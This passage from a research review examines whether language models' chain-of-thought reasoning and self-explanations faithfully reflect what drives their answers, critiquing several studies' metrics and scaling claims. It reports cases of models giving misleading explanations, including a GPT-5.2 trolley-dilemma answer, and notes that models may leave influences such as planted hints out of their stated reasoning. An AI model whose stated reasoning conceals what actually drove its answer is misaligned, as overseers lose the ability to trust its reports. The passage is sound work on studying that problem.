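| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
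| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied most on its reasoning on the tasks where it was least accurate without reasoning. The gain in accuracy from reasoning predicted this reliance less well. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it made wrong answers correct.

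To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured the percentage of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which takes less compute than the two fuller tests. They took a high percentage as a sign that the model relies little on its written reasoning, and so that the reasoning is less faithful. They justified using this measure by noting that it predicted the results of the fuller tests, such as the order of the eight benchmarks. But that order compares benchmarks for one model, and the measure may still rank different models incorrectly on the same benchmark.

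The model family ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model, and on six of those it did so more often than any other model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that models below 13 billion parameters could not yet use written reasoning, since they gained little or no accuracy from it, while the largest models could often do without it. They conclude that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task.

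They then checked this on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty. Agreement between the two answers rose with model size for every length of sum, and at each model size it was higher for easier sums. There was no peak at 13 billion parameters on this task.

The paper's abstract limits the finding to "most tasks we study". The blog post that introduced the paper, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, states more broadly that larger language models tend to ignore their reasoning more often than smaller ones, and suggests using smaller models when faithfulness is important. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) cites Lanham and colleagues as having found that larger models are generally more faithful, the opposite of what they reported. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large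 Language Models* (2025) cites other work that did find larger models more faithful.

### Three more families and a correction for favourite letters

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, asked whether the peak at 13 billion was a property of language models in general. They could not test the original family, because Anthropic offered the public only one size of model at a time and might have changed it since. They instead ran the same eight benchmarks on three families with open weights:

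- Llama 2, in its chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters;
- FLAN-T5, from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, together with the related FLAN-UL2 at 20 billion;
- Pythia DPO, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which consists of Pythia models with further training on human preferences.

The measure they took from Lanham and colleagues is

$$U=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{NoCoT}(x)=\text{CoT}(x)\big]$$

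where $D$ is the set of questions, $\text{NoCoT}(x)$ and $\text{CoT}(x)$ are the model's answers to question $x$ without and with a chain of thought, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Bentham and colleagues call $U$ unfaithfulness, so a low value is good.

The peak at 13 billion parameters did not hold across model families. In Llama 2, agreement between the two answers rose from the smallest model upwards, so any turning point lies below 7 billion parameters. Bentham and colleagues put the turning point for Pythia DPO at 1 billion. FLAN-T5 showed no trend on its own, but agreement increased when they added FLAN-UL2. On addition, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was the most faithful for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, although three sizes are too few to locate a turning point.

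Llama 2 provides the best evidence of the three. The Pythia DPO models score close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, on most of the benchmarks at every size, so their turning point cannot mark the size at which they became capable. This turning point also depends on the order of the answer options. Between 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, average agreement over the eight benchmarks rises from 24% to 30% with the original order but falls from 36% to 29% with the options shuffled. The FLAN-T5 results appear to contain an error, because the appendix gives three different sizes exactly the same accuracy and agreement on ARC-Easy. All three score close to guessing, including the model with 11.3 billion parameters, whereas the 248-million-parameter model gets about half of the questions right.

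Bentham and colleagues then pointed out that the measure can mislead, because a model that cannot do a task may still be biased towards one answer letter. The smallest Pythia DPO model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 100% of ARC-Easy questions, but was right on only 23%. A model that always picks "A" scores as completely unfaithful, but we cannot tell from its matching answers how it uses its reasoning.

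To correct for this, they asked each question twice without a chain of thought, with the answer options in a different order the second time, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They divided the original measure by that rate:

$$N=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{NoCoT}(x)=\text{NoCoT}(\tilde{x})\big],\qquad U_{\text{norm}}=\frac{U}{N}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the question with its options shuffled. If a model always picks "A", both $U$ and $N$ are 1, and so is the normalised score. A model that knows the answers follows the correct option when it moves, so with four options in random order it picks the same letter about a quarter of the time. If it gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% of questions, its normalised score is 0.90 / 0.25, or 3.6. The score can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage. A value near 1 means that a preference for certain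 letters could account for all the agreement.

After this correction, the small models no longer looked less faithful than the large ones, and the V shape in the Pythia DPO results became much shallower. The corrected scores also followed accuracy closely. In a straight-line fit across all models and benchmarks, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected scores, compared with 2.5% in the original ones. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure is a poor guide to faithfulness and rejected the idea that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning.

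The correction itself produces some of this fit. Larger models choose the same letter less often after a shuffle, so $N$ falls as models become more capable, and dividing by a smaller number raises their scores. But this can't be the whole explanation. Bentham and colleagues also tried showing the options in one order without reasoning and in another order with it, then comparing the content of the two answers. This needs no division, and the fit with accuracy was even closer, with an R² of 0.862. Agreement for the smallest Pythia DPO model on ARC-Easy fell from 100% to 25%, while for the largest Llama 2 model it fell only from 92% to 89%. (The comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of reordering, which is why Bentham and colleagues prefer the normalised score.)

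### Why accurate models must agree with themselves

The link with accuracy follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of questions with a chain of thought and on a share $b$ without one. It is wrong with the chain on $1-a$ and wrong without it on $1-b$. Even if these errors never fall on the same question, together they cover at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$ of the questions. On all the rest, both answers are right, and since each question has only one right answer, they must be the same. Therefore

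$$\text{agreement}\;\ge\;1-(1-a)-(1-b)\;=\;a+b-1$$

A model that scores 95% with written reasoning and 90% without it must give the same answer both ways on at least 85% of questions, however it produces those answers. The 175-billion-parameter model in the first table scores 96% on ARC-Easy both ways, so its answers can differ on at most about 8% of questions. On AQuA, the two accuracies add up to less than 100%, so they don't limit how often the answers can differ.

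Bentham and colleagues report both accuracies for every model, so we can compare how many answers changed with the most that could have changed. The table covers Llama 2 on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers that changed | Most that could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 7B | 75% | 73% | 24% | 52% |
| ARC-Easy | 13B | 84% | 83% | 17% | 33% |
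| ARC-Easy | 70B | 92% | 92% | 8% | 16% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 59% | 57% | 38% | 83% |
| OpenBookQA | 13B | 64% | 65% | 33% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA | 70B | 75% | 74% | 26% | 51% |
| AQuA | 7B | 22% | 22% | 54% | 100% |
| AQuA | 13B | 21% | 24% | 60% | 100% |
| AQuA | 70B | 26% | 35% | 61% | 100% |

On ARC-Easy, the share of answers that changed fell by two thirds from the smallest model to the largest, which is a steep loss of faithfulness by the original measure. But the maximum share that could change fell just as steeply, and the actual share was about half of that maximum at every model size. OpenBookQA shows the same pattern. On AQuA, where even the largest model is usually wrong, answers changed slightly more often as model size increased.

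From the 7 to the 70 billion parameter Llama 2 model, changed answers as a share of the possible maximum rose or held steady on seven of the eight benchmarks. The share fell only on LogiQA, from 48% to 42%. Llama 2 is too inaccurate on LogiQA for the bound to apply, so something else must have caused that drop. These results show that rising accuracy can produce most of the apparent loss of reliance in Llama 2 without any change in how the models use their reasoning. The ratio is not a corrected measure of faithfulness, though, because the maximum is an extreme case in which the two sets of errors never overlap.

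The format of the questions may also explain why addition showed no peak in Anthropic's models. In multiple choice, a weak model can give the same answer twice by luck or because it favours a letter. In addition problems, the model writes a number, and a model that gets a long sum wrong twice will rarely write the same wrong number. Agreement between the two answers therefore starts near zero and rises with accuracy. The smallest models then look the most faithful because their errors are inconsistent.

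### A task in which every correct step is known

The same-answer measure compares two separate runs of a model. A more direct test changes a step inside the reasoning and checks what follows, but on ordinary questions it is often unclear what should follow. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoids this problem with an artificial task. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the prompt lists 2 to 24 swaps of two boxes. The model writes out the contents of all four boxes after each swap and then gives the final arrangement. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

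Suppose the boxes start as A B C D. Swapping the first two gives B A C D, and swapping the second and third then gives B C A D. Xin replaces one written step with a different valid arrangement, for instance C A B D in place of B A C D, and lets the model continue. If the model works from the edited step, it gets C B A D. If it ignores the edit and returns to the correct sequence, it gets B C A D, which Xin calls a repair. Xin measures reliance by the follows-edit rate, the share of problems on which the model's later steps and final answer follow from the edited step.

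The models came from four families with open weights: Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Each saw 1,800 problems. The follows-edit rate rose with size in all three families that had a range of sizes and models able to do the task:

- in Qwen3 after post-training, from 18% at 0.6 billion parameters to nearly 100% at 14 billion;
- in Gemma 3, from 27% at 1 billion to 98% at 12 billion;
- in Llama 3, from 7% at 1 billion to 73% at 8 billion.

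The trend with model size in Qwen3 is the opposite of the one Lanham and colleagues found. An S-shaped curve fitted to the Qwen3 results reaches its halfway point at about 1 billion parameters.

Reliance tracked the models' skill at the task even more closely than it tracked their size. Xin measured skill as step accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's own unedited steps were correct up to the point of the edit. Across all models, step accuracy and the follows-edit rate correlated at 0.99. Xin concludes that equally capable models rely about equally on their written reasoning, whatever their size or family.

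The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Xin counts 25 models, but the paper's tables list 24 distinct models plus a copy of Qwen3 4B compressed by storing its weights at lower precision. Eight of the 24 are OLMo 2 versions saved during or after two training runs. Seven of those eight are close to zero on both measures, while ten other entries are above 85% on both. Two clusters at opposite ends of a scale produce a high correlation almost regardless of how the models between them score. Models with similar step accuracy can also differ noticeably in how often they follow edits. Llama 3.1 8B has a step accuracy of 85% and follows 73% of edits, while the post-trained Qwen3 8B has a step accuracy of 89% and follows 94%.

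To separate size from skill, Xin kept only the problems on which a model had been correct up to the edit, and only the 12 models with a step accuracy of at least 50%. The follows-edit rate still rose with size, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (p = 0.002). These 12 models are not independent either. Eight are Qwen3 models at four sizes, each before and after post-training, so the 12 come from only eight pretraining runs. If each Qwen3 pair is averaged and counted once, the correlation is still about 0.83. But with only eight observations, a correlation this strong would arise by chance between 1% and 2% of the time, instead of 0.2%.

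The Qwen3 pairs also allow a comparison between models of the same size with and without post-training, which few studies can make. The last two columns cover only the problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to the edit.

| Qwen3 size | Step accuracy, before post-training | Step accuracy, after | Follows edit, before | Follows edit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21.6% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 43.5% |
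| 1.7B | 53.3% | 93.4% | 58.3% | 86.1% |
| 4B | 96.6% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| 8B | 97.9% | 88.8% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| 14B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

In models with 4 billion or more parameters, post-training changed the follows-edit rate by less than three points. The one large difference, at 1.7 billion, coincides with a large gain in step accuracy. Xin concludes that post-training changes a model's reliance on its written reasoning only by making a weak model better at the task. The result covers one family's post-training, and Xin switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before replying. The result therefore doesn't show whether training a model to reason at length changes its reliance.

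### Following an edit also takes skill

A model can fail to follow an edit because it ignores the written step, or because it starts from that step but makes a mistake with a later swap. Only the first means that the model isn't relying on its written reasoning. Xin's breakdown of the results lets us tell how often each happened.

The post-trained Qwen3 0.6B followed 18% of edits and repaired 3%. When it did one or the other, it followed the edit about six times out of seven. In 55% of cases it produced a sequence that matched neither the edited sequence nor the correct one, and in 24% it gave no usable answer. Its repairs may be luck, since a random arrangement would be correct 4% of the time. No model repaired more than 6% of edits.

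Most of the rise with size therefore comes from larger models being better able to carry out the remaining swaps. Keeping only the problems on which the model was right before the edit does not remove this effect, because the model may still go wrong afterwards. Llama 3.2 3B is right up to the edit on 54% of problems, but with its own unedited reasoning it solves only 1% of the problems with 24 swaps. It could hardly follow an edit through a long sequence, however much it relied on its written steps. The data therefore do not establish Xin's inference that a small model's answer depends less on its steps even when it gets them right. A fairer comparison would have each model continue from both the correct step and the edited one, and check whether it does worse after the edit.

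Skill therefore distorts both measures, in opposite directions. Accurate models seem not to rely on their reasoning on the same-answer measure, because they have few wrong answers left to change, while inaccurate models seem not to rely on it on the follows-edit measure, because they cannot carry the edited step through to the end. A trend with size on either measure is therefore not direct evidence that models use their written reasoning more or less. To estimate how faithfulness relates to accuracy, researchers need to remove the average of each model and each task. Neither measure shows whether the text mentions everything that influenced the answer, such as a planted hint.

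### When the model needs the chain

Xin reconciles the two trends by asking whether a model can do the task without written steps. The models could not do this on box problems with four or more swaps. When Xin asked for the answer alone, the 12 capable models averaged 4.1%, almost exactly the rate for random guessing, and the largest did not do significantly better. When a task requires written steps, a better model will carry them out more reliably, and its answer will follow them more closely. On school science questions, larger models can more often answer without written steps, so removing the reasoning makes less difference. Larger models can therefore appear to rely less on their written reasoning for the easy science questions and more for the box problems.

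Lanham and colleagues' addition results fit part of this account, since at any given model size the answers depended more on reasoning when the sums were harder. A claim about size and reliance should therefore specify how well the models do the task without a chain of thought. Larger models may rely less on their reasoning for questions they can answer directly, but Xin's results show that they do not rely less on it for every task.

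But the kind of task cannot be the whole explanation, because the two measures can give different results for the same model on the same problems. The post-trained Qwen3 14B solves 58% of the two-swap problems without writing any steps, and practically all of them with steps. Its two answers therefore agree on about 58% of these problems, which the same-answer measure would count as a lack of reliance. Yet the model followed the edit on 99.6% of all 1,800 problems. Even if every failure was among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed the edit on at least 97% of those. The model can often solve these problems without written steps, but it almost always uses the steps when they are there.

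For this reason, a high same-answer rate is weak evidence that a model ignores its reasoning. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning gives better evidence. On ARC-Easy, the mistakes rarely changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answers, so those answers did not depend much on the written reasoning. But Lanham and colleagues ran this test at only one model size, to save computing time, so it does not show whether larger models rely less on their reasoning.

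Xin also discusses a 2026 study of 13 models in which larger models lost much less accuracy when researchers inserted errors into mathematical reasoning. This seems to conflict with the rising follows-edit rate. Xin argues that an arithmetic error usually contradicts information in the question, so a capable model can recompute the figure, whereas recovering from an edited box arrangement would mean silently redoing every swap from the start. This overstates the difficulty, because when the edit comes after the first step, the previous correct arrangement is still in the text and the model would need to redo only one swap. However, the edited arrangement is also a possible one, so it doesn't look wrong unless the model checks it. The two results are compatible if larger models are better at noticing obvious errors but don't routinely check steps that look normal.

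The evidence for rising reliance comes from a single-author preprint that studied one artificial task and tested no model above 14 billion parameters. The prompt also requires the model to write every arrangement in a fixed format, which may encourage it to continue from whatever the last line contains. People rarely ask for reasoning in that form, and in ordinary prose a model can mention a step without using it. The trend could also reverse in larger models. As Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the share of two-swap problems it solved without written steps rose from 9% to 58%. Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually as this ability grows, although Qwen3 14B shows no sign of a decline yet. Repeating the edits on larger models that can solve four or eight swaps without written steps would test that prediction.

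## Whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully

Since a self-explanation usually comes after the answer, researchers test whether it correctly describes what influenced the model. Larger models do better on most of these tests, in contrast to the best-known claim about written reasoning, which is that larger models rely on it less. However, much of the improvement happens among small models.

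Early results varied too much to show a trend. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) had models classify a text and then explain the answer by rewriting the text so that the answer would change, listing the words the answer depended on, or blacking those words out. They then gave the altered text to the same model in a new session. A rewrite passed if the answer changed as requested, and the other two passed if the model could no longer answer.

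They tested five models from three families on four tasks. On film reviews, rewriting worked best for Llama 2, listing words for Mistral, and blacking out words for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model's rewrites were faithful only on film reviews, while its word lists were faithful on two of the other three tasks but not on film reviews. Faithfulness generally rose with size, but only Llama 2 and Falcon were tested at two sizes, and Falcon was an exception. Falcon 40B was also slightly less accurate than Falcon 7B, so the exception may have more to do with capability than with size.

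### Scoring explanations by inserting words

The largest study of self-explanations uses the counterfactual test, which checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen 2.5 72B. The text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the task is to judge whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model first gave almost all its probability to the answer that the text leaves this open. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave a probability of 93.8% that he was outdoors. Its explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, failed the faithfulness test because it did not mention "greyish".

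The original score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input every time, which doesn't show which words mattered. The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) fixes this by also counting words that had little effect. It measures how far each word shifted the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.94 for "greyish"), and calculates the correlation between that shift and whether the explanation mentions the word.

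Some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues propose a simpler version called phi-CCT. It replaces the size of the shift with a yes or no: did the answer change? If explanations mention a share $h$ of the words that changed the answer and a share $f$ of the words that didn't, and $k$ is the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others, then

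$$\text{phi-CCT}=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h-f)}{\sqrt{(kh+f)\,\big(k(1-h)+1-f\big)}}$$

Across the study's experimental settings, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, while the original score accounted for only 9%.

The correlation has a weakness of its own, which the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Type of explanation | Answer-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Original score | phi-CCT if 5% of insertions change the answer | phi-CCT if 50% do |
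|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Detailed | 80% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Repeats the input | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined |

The concise explanations score higher than the detailed ones when few insertions change the answer, and lower when many do, even though the explanations themselves don't change. When answer-changing words are rare, most of the words a detailed explanation mentions are irrelevant, which lowers the correlation. In the real data they were often very rare. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. The same problem affects comparisons between model sizes, because a larger model may change its answer more or less often than a smaller one.

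F-AUROC, the study's other new score, avoids this. The researchers ask for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot $h$ against $f$ for each length. They then add the corner points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything, and take the area under the outer boundary of all the points as the score. A model that mentions words regardless of their effect scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The concise and detailed explanations in the table would together give 0.74, however many insertions change the answer.

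### Results from 75 models

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families on three common-sense datasets: e-SNLI, ECQA (questions with five possible answers) and ComVE (pairs of sentences, one of which makes no sense). They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the texts, then used a language model to select the 5% of altered texts that sounded most natural. This left 20,000 insertions per dataset.

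Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones. All the faithfulness scores also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC was the most closely correlated with it. Because accuracy also rose with size within families, these results don't show whether size affects faithfulness apart from its effect on accuracy.

Explanation length changed the scores even within one model. Qwen 2.5 72B seemed more faithful on both CCT and phi-CCT when researchers asked it for concise explanations, which mentioned fewer of the words that mattered but also fewer irrelevant ones.

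Length may also explain the mixed results for instruction tuning, which the sample covers with 34 pairs of models before and after tuning. The untuned models imitated human-written explanations in the prompt, while the tuned ones could also explain their answers without such examples. The tuned models had higher phi-CCT scores on ECQA, but the untuned ones did better on e-SNLI. The untuned models copied the length of the human explanations, which are longer than those of tuned models on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI. When Siegel and colleagues plotted $h$ against $f$ for Qwen 2.5, tuned and untuned models of the same size often lay along the same curve, whereas larger models had a better curve. Tuning let researchers control how much the model wrote, but it did not clearly make the model better at picking out the words that mattered.

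The test misses some forms of influence. If a text already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, adding a second one does not change that answer, even if the model uses it. The scoring program also checks only for the inserted word, so it misses synonyms and gives credit to an explanation that calls the word irrelevant.

Siegel and colleagues think the choice of tasks is a more important limit. On common-sense questions, a competent model's answer will often depend on the same words that a person would mention. Training a model to write explanations that people find plausible could then make those explanations faithful too, even if the model has no access to how it reached the answer. This has some support from the untuned models, which imitated human explanations and did about as well as the tuned ones. The trend might not hold where a model has a reason to hide what influenced it,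 for example if people would disapprove.

### Predicting a model's other answers

An explanation can also be useful because it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with 18 models and seven datasets. Most of the tasks were predictions about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. (Siegel is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

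They showed a second model, the predictor, one case and the first model's answer to it. The predictor then guessed the first model's answer to a similar case, once with the first model's explanation and once without. The similar cases were real records that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure, so they avoided the odd sentences that random insertions can produce. The normalised simulatability gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

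$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. This gain of 10.8 points is 36.5% of the possible 29.6, the highest share of any model. The lowest was 11.0%, for Qwen 3 0.6B. Each figure is an average over five predictors.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
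|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |

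The gain rose with every step in size in Qwen 3, although the last increase was within the margin of error. Mayne and colleagues also describe an upward trend in Gemma 3, but all of the increase came between 1 and 4 billion parameters. There was no clear trend among the commercial models. The three GPT-5 models, from nano to GPT-5.2, scored between 32.8% and 34.7%. In the Claude 4.5 family, the mid-range Sonnet (33.8%) scored higher than both the small Haiku (26.8%) and the large Opus (28.4%), and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but size stops mattering above a modest level of capability.

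The gain varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. On these dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%, so its explanations made the predictions worse. GPT-5.2 gave an especially misleading explanation when staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that it avoids intervening when the numbers of deaths are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

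Most of the gain doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop was statistically significant in all five families, which is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained, so the rise with size in Qwen 3 could largely reflect better explanations of the task in general. The comparison included only the top three models in each family, and the researchers did not report whether the advantage of self-explanation grew with size.

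The limits on the score also differ between models, as they do for attributions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are poorly suited to self-explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Siegel and colleagues removed this randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token. Mayne and colleagues measured its effect by asking two models the same questions many times. Even a predictor that knew each model's usual answers could have achieved a gain of at most 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' actual gains are almost equal, but Qwen's is 46% of its maximum and Gemma's is 38%.

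The measured benefit of explanations also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 or 12 points and that of the two stronger ones by about 5. The gap is narrower as a share of the room for improvement, with gains of about a third for the weaker predictors and just under a quarter for the stronger ones. The five predictors mostly agreed on which models had the more helpful explanations, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the gains.

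### Twelve points per doubling

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) make the most precise claim about size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Much as Madsen and colleagues had done, they asked models to edit a text as little as possible so that the model's own answer would change, then counted how often the answer flipped. According to their regression, which controls for dataset, model family and prompt wording, each doubling of model size adds 11.9 percentage points to this flip rate (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7).

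The analysis uses 60 flip rates from only ten models in two families, each tested on two tasks with three prompts. Testing a model six times gives more information about that model, but not about other sizes. If the confidence interval treats the 60 values as independent, it is too narrow. Kalyvas and colleagues call the analysis descriptive. The four Llama models also come from two releases, so they may differ in more than size.

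The next table gives the average flip rate over the three prompts.

| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 46% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 87% | 94% |

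The 11.9-point figure averages a steep rise among small models and a much flatter one among large models. On film reviews, Llama's flip rate nearly doubled between 3 and 8 billion parameters, then stayed the same up to 70 billion. A straight line with the 11.9-point slope predicts a rise of 37 points between 8 and 70 billion.

The line also fails outside the range of sizes tested. A tenfold increase in size is about 3.3 doublings, which would add about 40 points to the flip rate. Qwen 2.5 72B already has an average flip rate of about 90%, so extending the line to a model ten times as large gives a rate of about 130%, which is impossible.

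Kalyvas and colleagues also fitted a curve that can't exceed 100%, in which each doubling of size doubles the odds of success. It predicts about 99% for the model ten times as large. But even this curve predicts that Llama's success rate on film reviews would rise from 90% to almost 99% between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and it did not improve.

A high flip rate doesn't require much self-knowledge. To turn a negative review into a positive one, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging", and almost any competent classifier will change its answer. Madsen and colleagues made a similar point, that a model could pass such tests by imitating people well both when it answers and when it explains. Larger models may therefore do better because they are better at the task and at editing text. (Adjusting for accuracy would not settle this by itself, because greater accuracy may be how size improves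 faithfulness.)

### Training models to explain themselves

If training can make a model's self-explanations more faithful without changing its size, then differences in training could also contribute to a size trend. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested whether training has this effect on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, a family of instruction-tuned Llama 2 models. They used the same three types of explanation as Madsen and colleagues, but limited changes to a single word. They counted an explanation as faithful if the change altered the model's answer.

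Nobody has a set of perfectly faithful explanations to train on, so the researchers built approximate ones. They masked each word of a text in turn and found the one whose removal lowered the probability of the model's answer the most. For "I hate waking up early", this might be "hate". They then trained the model to name that word, black it out or replace it with one that would change the answer.

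Faithfulness improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation type. When the larger model judged the sentiment of social media posts, its share of faithful explanations rose from 14% to 26% for naming words, from 11% to 20% for blacking them out, and from 30% to 60% for replacing them. Training on the correct answers alone made little difference or reduced faithfulness in most cases, so the improvement didn't come merely from practice at the task.

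These gains transferred only partly to new tasks. When Doi and colleagues trained the larger model to name important words in social media posts, its faithfulness rose by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics. Training directly on those tasks had raised it by 12.2 and 9.6 points, so about half of the gain transferred. The other two types of explanation did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

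Transfer between types of explanation was more consistent. A model trained only to name words also became better at blacking them out and replacing them. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned a format, although some of the comparisons rest on fewer than 50 valid explanations. The model also named different words for different kinds of text, such as "hate" and "can't" for social media posts and "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it wasn't reusing a fixed list. But a model can do well on all three tests by finding a word that strongly affects the answer, so the results don't show that longer, free-form explanations would improve.

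Before this extra training, the 13-billion-parameter model was more faithful than the 7-billion one in only five of the nine combinations of task and explanation type. Its average advantage was about two points, far less than the 11.9 points per doubling in the regression, although single-word changes are a harder test. Training changed the scores much more than this near-doubling in size did. If developers give their larger models better post-training, that could account for part of an apparent size effect.

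### How far the 75 models reach

Siegel and colleagues studied a large sample of 75 models, but the models are closely related. Just over half, 38, are Qwen models from three generations. The 68 open-weight models come from 34 pretraining runs, since each tuned model shares its pretraining with an untuned one. The other seven are commercial models, most of undisclosed size.

Nine of the families have open weights and known sizes. If size made no difference, the chance of the largest model beating the smallest in all nine would be 1 in 512. But these families come from only five developers, and each developer may reuse data and methods from one generation to the next. Counting each developer once, as a rough correction, raises the probability to 1 in 32. This is still fairly good evidence of a trend, but much weaker than 75 independent models would provide.

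The sample makes it unlikely that the trend is limited to one company's models, at least on common-sense tasks when faithfulness is tested by inserting words. It can't establish that the trend continues in much larger models, because 20 of the 34 pretraining runs produced models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In the other two studies, most of the improvement had occurred by the time models reached between 4 and 32 billion parameters, depending on the model family and the task. The three sets of results are compatible if the faithfulness of self-explanations improves quickly with size among small models and then levels off.

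To tell whether larger models have better insight into their own decisions or are just better at the tasks, researchers need tasks on which the plausible explanation differs from the true one. Testing more models of the same kind wouldn't be enough. Siegel and colleagues suggest questions with several reasonable routes to an answer, with inserted words that affect only some of the routes. A model with insight into its decision should report the route it took, while one that only writes what people would expect would have no basis for identifying that route. Siegel and colleagues also suggest tasks that a model can do best only by using information it has been told to ignore, which would give it an incentive to leave the true cause out of its explanation.

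## How often reasoning models admit to using a hint

Researchers can tell whether an explanation leaves out an awkward cause only if they know what the cause was, so in the hint test they plant a hint in the prompt. They mostly use the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before replying. Published figures for how often one such model, DeepSeek-R1, admits to using a hint range from 39% to 95%, and differences between the tests could account for much of that range.

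### From a planted hint to a percentage

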